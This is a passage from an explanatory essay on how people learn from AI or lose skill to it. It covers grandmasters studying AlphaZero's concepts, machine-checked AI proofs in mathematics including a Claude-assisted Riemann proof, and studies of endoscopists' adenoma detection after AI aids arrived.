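They first checked whether each concept could be taught to another program. The student was a version of AlphaZero from partway through its training, which agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on the concept's positions improved faster on it. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

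The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the activity of AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They then tried to rebuild every concept from each set, and kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always rebuilt it more accurately. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left by the first filter, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have survived both. A concept that passes is unusual in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, although some player may still have had the idea.

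A concept in this form is a list of weights, which a chess player can't use, so Schut and colleagues turned each concept into puzzles. They searched for positions where the weights scored AlphaZero's chosen line above a worse line at every move, and treated AlphaZero's move as the solution.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster brought a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where it provoked Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king. In the line that AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still has the advantage, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

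### Testing four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines of play. Finally, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the puzzles between the first and final tests, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

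| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but the gain calculated from the counts is 9. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two.

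The fourth player's result could easily be luck, since it is a gain of only one puzzle. The first player's result is harder to attribute to luck. If that player had learned nothing and the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, the chance that all five correct answers would fall in the second set is only about 2 per cent. But the sets may not have been equally hard, and a lucky run is more likely to turn up among four players than in one.

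The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Nobody took both tests without studying AlphaZero's lines in between, so the gain may have come partly from practice with this kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. They think this is less likely with champions, because champions look for surprising ideas all the time. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student programs did. If the players who studied the concepts had improved more than this group, that would have been much stronger evidence that they had learned them. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and say a larger study is needed.

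Players also scored by choosing the same move as AlphaZero, so the scores do not show whether they knew why the move was right. Their written comments give some evidence about this. One grandmaster explained that a quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn advance that was "not natural". This does explain the move, but the player could see AlphaZero's line when giving the explanation. Others praised the ideas but found the positions very complicated.

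Nobody explained the concepts as well as they explained the moves. Schut and colleagues described the concepts in words but warned that their descriptions might miss some of the depth. They also admit that it is not clear exactly what two puzzles from the same concept have in common. The champions may therefore have learned to recognise when an idea applies without being able to put it into words. If so, they would find it hard to teach the idea except by showing more examples.

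### Why people could learn from these programs

Professional players apparently had to use a superhuman program, not just watch one win, to improve. Bilalić and colleagues summarise research by Choi and others in which the quality of professional moves stayed roughly level until early 2017, when such a program was released for free. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) also found that players' decisions seemed to improve when they could observe the AI's reasoning. With the program, a player at home could try a move and immediately see how much it lowered her chances of winning, which move the program rated highest and how it predicted the game would continue.

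This kind of feedback is rare outside games. A Go player can replay the same position fifty times in an evening and try bad moves without harm, whereas a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right and cannot start the same patient's treatment over. Go also has an agreed score, so a program can rate a move without anyone having to decide what counts as good. The program's rating is still only an estimate. Cerioli and colleagues note that particular arrangements of stones can cause systematic errors in neural networks, and a player who trusted the rating in such a position would learn something false.

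These conditions help explain why *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machine-discovered strategies changing how people solve problems. But good feedback would not have helped players who relied on the program instead of thinking for themselves. Learners in other subjects can easily copy an answer and move on, and Go players could do the same at home.

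Competition gives professional players a strong reason to understand what they learn from programs. A professional's income and reputation depend on games she plays without a program's help, against opponents who try to lead her into positions she has not prepared. If she has memorised a sequence without understanding it, she may lose once her opponent departs from it. The insurance assessors would face a comparable test only if their system broke down.

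## AI-written mathematics: proofs that are checked but not understood

A mathematician can accept a program's proof without understanding it and still be almost certain that the theorem is true, because another program can check every step. A Go player who copies a program's move without understanding it, by contrast, may lose the game. In 2026 AI systems proved several famous statements with machine-checked proofs that people did not understand, and mathematics became the clearest case of AI obscuring a field.

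### Proof by computer before AI

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this four-colour theorem in 1976. They showed that a smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show, one arrangement at a time, that such a map could contain none of them. This took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

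In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that people could not survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, meaning read it through and check it for themselves, as mathematicians had always been able to do with proofs. Anyone who accepted the theorem had to rely partly on a report of what a machine had done, much as a physicist relies on an experiment. Georges Gonthier reduced the risk of a programming error in 2005, when he finished a version of the proof that a proof assistant could check in full, but people still could not survey it.

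In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of his time, argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought the unease arose because people wanted to know why four colours suffice as well as that they do, and had little to do with error. In the 1970s he had proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. Outsiders found his papers hard to follow, and mathematicians began advising one another to stay out of the subject because they thought he would soon leave little to prove. Within a few years most people working on foliations had left, although plenty of good questions remained. Thurston concluded that he had given people answers when they wanted understanding. In his next subject he spent much more time explaining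 how he thought, and others went on to prove a great deal.

### How Lean checks a proof, and what it leaves unchecked

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. The AI proofs of 2026 mostly used one called Lean. To see how it works, take the claim that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, which is 3². The usual proof has four steps:

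1. The sum of no odd numbers is 0, which is 0².
2. Suppose the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*².
3. The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, so the new total is *n*² + 2*n* + 1.
4. That equals (*n* + 1)², so the claim passes from each number to the next and holds for all of them.

In Lean, the author writes the claim in formal notation and justifies each step by an axiom, a definition or a theorem that Lean has already checked. Many of those theorems come from Mathlib, a large shared library. A small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows. If the author types 2*n* + 3 in the third step, the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel applies the same test whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof.

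The kernel cannot check whether the formal claim is the one the author intended. Suppose she wants to state that the odd numbers 2*k* − 1, added from *k* = 1 to *n*, make *n*², but she starts the sum at *k* = 0 by mistake. In ordinary arithmetic the first term is then −1, so for *n* = 3 the total is 8 instead of 9 and the claim is false. But Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, and by convention subtraction on them gives 0 when the result would be negative. The first term is therefore 0, the total is 9, and the kernel will accept a proof of the general formula. Every step in the proof is valid, but a reader who takes the minus sign in the usual way will believe something false.

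The kernel's approval also doesn't show why the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², which can be seen by arranging dots in squares. One dot and three more around its corner make a 2-by-2 square, and five around that make a 3-by-3 square, so each odd number is the L-shaped border that turns one square into the next. Someone who has seen this can add up the even numbers in a similar way, using rectangles, which a person who knows only that Lean accepted the proof would have no reason to try. Two dots make a 1-by-2 rectangle, four more make it 2-by-3 and six more make it 3-by-4, so the first *n* even numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1).

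People can learn a lot by writing a formal proof themselves. In 2020 the German mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a difficult theorem of his because he was not quite sure of the proof. A team led by Johan Commelin confirmed the critical part in about half a year, and Scholze said he had learned from the work what made his own argument succeed. The team had to understand the argument to write it in Lean, but nobody has to understand it if an AI writes the formal proof.

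### The Erdős problems and Navier–Stokes

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of the many hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that were still open. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding forgotten papers does help people understand their field, but it is different from solving an open problem.

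The research group Epoch AI then set up a stricter test. Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered especially hard and interesting, all unsolved in August 2026. An AI system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with 72 hours and $300 of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, at a cost of more than $220,000. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through a single release by OpenAI that month.

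Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how much human reading such a test still needs. A checking program compares the submission with a trusted copy of the problem, so a system cannot pass by proving something easier. Most of the trusted copies came from a library maintained by Google DeepMind. An AI wrote the others, and Bloom read each of these to make sure it matched the original problem. This is far less work than reading the proofs, but the reader has to know what the problem means.

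On 8 September, OpenAI made the much larger claim that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smooth flow to break down, with speeds that grow without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute in the United States has offered $1 million since 2000 for settling whether this can happen. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours putting it into Lean.

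OpenAI first presented its Navier-Stokes result on a call with reporters, before outsiders had seen the proof (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*). More than 8,000 people signed a statement by mathematicians complaining that OpenAI had left no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. Two mathematicians working in the area, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which it denies. In November the two announced a stronger solution of their own. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* treats OpenAI's result as a solution and theirs as an improvement on it. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

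### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. They covered 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, almost every result came from one agent answering one prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

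Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. If each group has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. OpenAI warned that the results without one might contain errors. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'*. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign that Lean's kernel would catch. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but with some serious errors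 among those that nobody has formalised.

The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (an important open question about which computing problems are hard to solve even approximately) and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. Mathematicians had confirmed neither when the manuscripts were released, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Claims this important normally take months or years to check by hand.

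Mathematicians who tried to read the manuscripts had mixed experiences. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his area and found that seven were relevant and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he had seen did better at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin" (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)).

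Even if the papers had been well written, there would have been too few experts to read them. At one week per manuscript, one expert would need nearly 14 years to get through the whole set. Referees had already struggled to check even single proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a computer-assisted proof that the way grocers usually stack oranges is the densest possible. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct. Hales then led a team that spent more than a decade producing a formal proof.

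Lean can check correctness, the part of refereeing that those experts could not manage, but they would still have to judge without its help whether a result is new and worthwhile. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge in which AI systems tried to solve ten research problems, and experts soon doubted several answers that had looked credible. Originality is even harder to judge than correctness, according to Scientific American, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto pointed out that nothing in mathematics is wholly without precedent.

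### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Some lie at the negative even integers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part ½, which places them on a single line.

Two of OpenAI's October manuscripts made weaker claims, one that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8 and the other that none has a real part greater than 11/12. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have worked through this "quasi-Riemann" proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who had developed some of the techniques behind the 11/12 version with Maksym Radziwiłł, was among those examining it. He said on 22 October that he believed it was correct, though he and others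 were still reviewing it (kwnorton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*). A person had edited the text for readability and the readers already knew some of the methods, which probably helped them work through it.

On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the proof was correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checking programs, two of which have themselves been formally proved unable to accept an invalid argument. Other tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched Mathlib's statement of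 the hypothesis.

The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a more general version, which the joint statement does not mention. The certificate also settles OpenAI's two limits, because if every other zero has real part ½, none lies beyond 7/8. The limits are therefore correct even if someone finds a mistake in the October manuscripts.

Anyone can open Alpöge's file and look at any step, but reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Durán and Formanek would say that readers have access to the file but cannot survey it, as with the printout of a neural network. But the file's length may exaggerate the difficulty. Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model settled a question by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly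 because the Lean version had to prove from scratch a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

Alpöge understands part of the argument. He explains that it builds on Sergei Stepanov's solution to an easier, related problem. Stepanov's method needs an ingredient that has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers, and Claude suggested a way to imitate it. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof enormously, perhaps immediately (thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). But he admits he is publishing it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

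James Maynard of Oxford, who won the Fields Medal for his work on prime numbers, was "super excited" by news of the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" to get it from an AI. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports him as saying that nobody fully understands the proof yet. Mathematicians may even learn why the hypothesis is true from another proof, such as the draft of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written without AI, though he says it is far from ready.

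### Rules for publishing AI proofs

Mathematicians began to write rules before the largest results appeared. On 2 June 2026, a working group of 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, with recommendations for researchers, institutions, governments and companies. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Its concerns include the reliability of automatically generated results and credit for the people whose work they build on, according to the London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. In *The Leiden Declaration*, the critic profbachman agrees with most of the declaration's values but thinks its recommendations do more to protect the culture of mathematics.

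The problem of credit came up again in August, when OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. Francesco Fournier-Facio argued that two earlier papers had already made progress on one of the problems, although the press release gave the impression that people were stuck (Scientific American). A missing citation also makes a proof harder to understand, since readers often rely on the earlier work it builds on.

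In September OpenAI set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians. The group urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and to avoid turning mathematics into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI consulted the group about the October release and gave figures for the computing used, but did not publish the prompts or name the model. Sutherland also wants to see the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, a mathematician cannot judge how far to trust a manuscript that has no Lean proof.

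Since 2023, arXiv, the website where most mathematicians post their papers before journal publication, has barred AI tools from being listed as authors and held the human authors responsible for everything in a paper. OpenAI argues in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it would be misleading for people to claim authorship of a proof that an AI produced entirely. OpenAI's staff instead take responsibility for the correctness of the ten results. This partly meets Koskinen's objection that nobody can answer for the output of an opaque system. With a Lean proof, a person can answer for a theorem without understanding the argument, but she couldn't explain to a colleague how it works.

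The Clay Institute had not decided by December whether to award Alpöge the Riemann prize. Its rules call for the proof to be published and then to gain general acceptance among mathematicians over at least two years, which would give people time to read it. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says those rules date from before AI.

### Does a checked proof still need a reader?

For some purposes, nobody needs to understand a verified proof. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below 10³⁰ is off by less than one part in a trillion. Anyone can now use that bound without assuming the hypothesis. A reliabilist would say they are justified because several well-tested programs accepted the proof. Hardwig wanted the chain of trust to end with a person who has the evidence, but the lack of such a person seems a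 poor reason to reject a result on which so many independent checks agree.

People who rely on a theorem because Lean has checked its proof still depend on someone who understands the formal statement. Number theorists have used the zeta function for more than a century and would probably notice a mistake in Mathlib's definition of it. But a paper on a new and specialised question may use definitions that few people know well, and an AI may have written the formal versions. Mathematicians learn what a definition means largely by using it in proofs. If they stopped working through proofs, they might gradually become worse at judging whether a formal statement has the intended meaning, which Lean can't check.

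Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so they learned little that was unexpected about prime numbers from the certificate. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Any such mathematics is now somewhere in the 17 million lines, but people can't use it on other problems until someone works out what it is. This supports Thurston's view, at least for theorems whose truth nobody seriously doubted.

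Optimists reply that people can come to understand verified results later. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the October release the start of a new era, and Bridson expects understanding of the Riemann proof to take time. They could both cite the quasi-Riemann manuscripts, which experts worked through within weeks. Mathematicians are also better placed than the chess champions who studied AlphaZero's moves, because a proof contains the whole argument. And studying a result that Lean has accepted is a safer use of time than studying one whose proof might turn out to have a serious error.

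AI could also write the explanation. OpenAI has promised better exposition in later releases and money for workshops on the results. But a kernel checks only the formal proof, so an explanation in English could be clear, persuasive and wrong about which step is crucial. Asking another model may not settle whether it is right. When Lee asked ChatGPT about the October papers, the answer described at least one of the prominent results as a serious hallucination. Without a Lean proof, a reader would struggle to tell which model's output was wrong. A better test is whether a mathematician who has read the explanation can solve a related problem without the AI, as someone who has seen the squares of dots can add up the even numbers.

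Both replies assume that someone will want to read the proofs. The Association for Human Mathematics, which called the October release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Thurston's experience suggests that young researchers may also quietly avoid a subject if they expect a model to finish it first. Although the Riemann proof will have many readers, a correct but unreadable paper on a minor problem may have none. That problem would then no longer be open, even though no one had learned how to solve it.

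## Colonoscopy: specialists' detection rates after AI arrived

Nobody can check a colonoscopy as thoroughly as Lean can check a mathematical proof, because a growth the doctor misses stays in the patient and is never recorded. Hospitals therefore judge these doctors by how often they find growths. A 2025 Polish study reported that within months of starting to use AI, very experienced specialists found growths less often when they worked without it. The study became the best-known evidence that AI can deskill professionals.

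### The search and how hospitals score it

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while checking the lining for small growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer over the years, and the endoscopist can usually remove them during the procedure. Adenomas are easy to miss because they may be flat, a few millimetres wide or tucked behind a fold.

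The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate measures whether a doctor notices growths, which is only part of understanding the disease. It also depends on which patients she sees. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 15 per cent of younger ones, so a doctor's rate can fall with no change in her skill if she starts seeing younger patients.

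The AI aid analyses the video as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one. The software does not steer the camera, so it cannot mark a polyp that never comes into view.

### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The software switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with those from roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies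 at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

| Period | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, AI switched off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, AI switched on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but its true size could be much smaller or larger.

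The doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, about as often after the software arrived as before (0.063 per colonoscopy, compared with 0.062). They found six cancers before it arrived and eight afterwards. The adenomas they missed may therefore have been mostly less dangerous ones, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

### Lost skill or a less careful search?

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and others in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while the software was running. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov interpret this as doctors starting to look for the software's boxes instead of the polyps. In another experiment with mammograms, doctors detected less when they expected help from a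 computer.

The eye-movement experiment shows only what happens while the software is on. The habit could explain the Polish result only if it persisted on days when the doctors knew no boxes would appear. That is plausible, but nobody tracked their eyes on those days.

If AI did cause the fall, it probably made the doctors search less hard rather than forget what an adenoma looks like. They still performed at least 648 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, only 18 per cent fewer than in the earlier one. Reduced effort might be quicker to reverse than a lost skill.

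Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, interpret the change more favourably, as "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on the software to spot polyps may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining or deciding which growths matter. This may happen, but the Polish study is weak evidence for it because it did not show that the doctors had improved at anything else.

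### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, just as the insurance manager who tests only her own team has no comparison group. A general trend, a change in patients or the season could therefore each have lowered the detection rate, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which would raise it. After adjusting for both, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after AI arrived. However, they adjusted for age only by whether a patient was over or under 60, so a 61-year-old was treated the same as an 85-year-old. They also did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

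Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to see people on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since they had stopped screening, but people from the waiting lists may have differed from earlier patients. If the doctors had to hurry, they could have withdrawn the camera faster and missed more, but the study has no record of withdrawal times.

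The results with AI switched on also cast doubt on the idea that AI merely made these doctors careless when they worked without it. In an earlier trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken them from 28 to about 34 per cent. They reached only 25 per cent with its help. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or perhaps the doctors searched less carefully with or without AI. The software may also have been less useful than in the trial. The study's data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

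Doctors could not have caused the fall by saving difficult patients for the AI, because the date determined whether the AI was on. But the rate fell by 12 percentage points at the centre where it had started highest and by 8 at the next highest, compared with only about 4 and 1 at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good period to be followed by a more ordinary one.

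The researchers defend the short study period by arguing that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. This is a good answer to worries about slow trends, but not to the change in patients in January. In reply to the letters, three of the researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

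### What the press made of it

The centres kept the software and switched it off on certain days, but Fortune (2025) reported that doctors did worse after having the tools "taken away". In their reply, the researchers also speak loosely of AI being withdrawn. HealthDay (2025) said that the doctors' ability to detect precancerous growths had decreased by 20 per cent. The detection rate fell six points from 28.4 per cent, which is a drop of about a fifth, but a reader could easily take HealthDay's figure to mean 20 percentage points. The study found no sign that doctors were missing cancers, though Reiss's headline, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, could suggest that they were.

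Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* says the study shows "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities", which assumes that AI caused the fall in detection rates. Specialists also overstated the findings. A comment published with the study, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. An editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, said the fall was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but the study did not include any.

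### Norway and Japan find no fall

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

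| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors had higher detection rates with the software. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its original rate, after adjustment for differences between patients.

This is weaker evidence against the Polish finding than it looks. The software had not measurably helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The researchers also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small ones. Even for larger polyps, the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall in detection rate of about five percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may search less carefully while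 they alternate between working with and without AI, then recover once they stop using it.

For the less experienced doctors, the last phase of the study came about 17 months after the first, on average. After adjustment, they had not improved in that time, although some improvement might have been expected. AI may have kept them from learning, or they may already have reached the level at which trainees usually stop improving. The study had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

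A Japanese hospital offers a closer comparison with Poland because its doctors kept alternating between working with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues put the software in half of the hospital's endoscopy rooms and compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent continued to improve when working without AI, while those who started lower showed no significant change. This counts against the idea that alternating always makes doctors careless. But the study covered a single hospital, the team included developers of the software, and three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a small loss of skill.

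Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese data had found more large adenomas and cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the AI's boxes draw attention to trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers report 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. They think the patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed, since the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across and a doctor would hardly need software to see them. Their explanation seems likelier, but only a randomised trial could confirm it.

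### When the gain outweighs the loss

Even if the fall in Poland is real, patients could still be better off with AI. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined data from 48 randomised trials, covering almost 39,000 patients. The software used in Poland raised the detection rate by 26 per cent relative to colonoscopy without AI.

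Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors in them often work both with and without AI. If using AI had already lowered their unaided detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a 26 per cent gain would only raise it to 28.2 per cent, close to the original rate. This objection applies less to a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies on American veterans, which compared whole facilities. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that did not.

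Suppose, then, that doctors who start at 28.4 per cent reach 32.4 with AI but drop to 22.4 without it. Their average depends on how often the software is available:

average rate = (share with AI × 32.4) + (share without AI × 22.4)

If doctors have AI for 90 per cent of procedures, their average detection rate is 31.4 per cent, up from 28.4 per cent before AI arrived. At 60 per cent of procedures, the average is the same as before. At 50 per cent, it falls to 27.4 per cent, and the hospital would have done better without AI. With the rates recorded in Poland, the average would stay below the original rate however often doctors used AI, because they found less with it than they had before it arrived.

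A doctor also has to find polyps unaided when the software is running but misses them. In an invented example, 100 polyps appear on the screen and the software marks 90. A doctor who keeps searching might find 7 of the other 10, while one who only watches for the software's boxes finds none. The second doctor may still find more polyps than she would without the software, but the ones she misses tend to be the kinds it detects poorly. These may include serrated lesions, which are often flat and can become cancerous. The Polish study left serrated lesions out of its detection rate, and its researchers say the decline in detection could be greater for them because they take more effort to spot.

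The gain is not dependable either. *COMPUTER-AIDED COLONOSCOPY ALERT FATIGUE AND ITS EFFECT ON ADENOMA DETECTION* covers 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 50 per cent of their first three patients of the day but in 40 per cent of later ones, about the same as without AI. The association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes a trial at expert centres that found no significant benefit for people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer.

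Finding more adenomas matters only if it prevents cancer. Many of the extra adenomas found with AI are very small, and no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI leads to fewer cancers or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. A conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network found cancer in 0.11 per cent of patients 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21 per cent before it. But this study, too, compared two periods, and other things may have improved between them.

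### The rest of medicine

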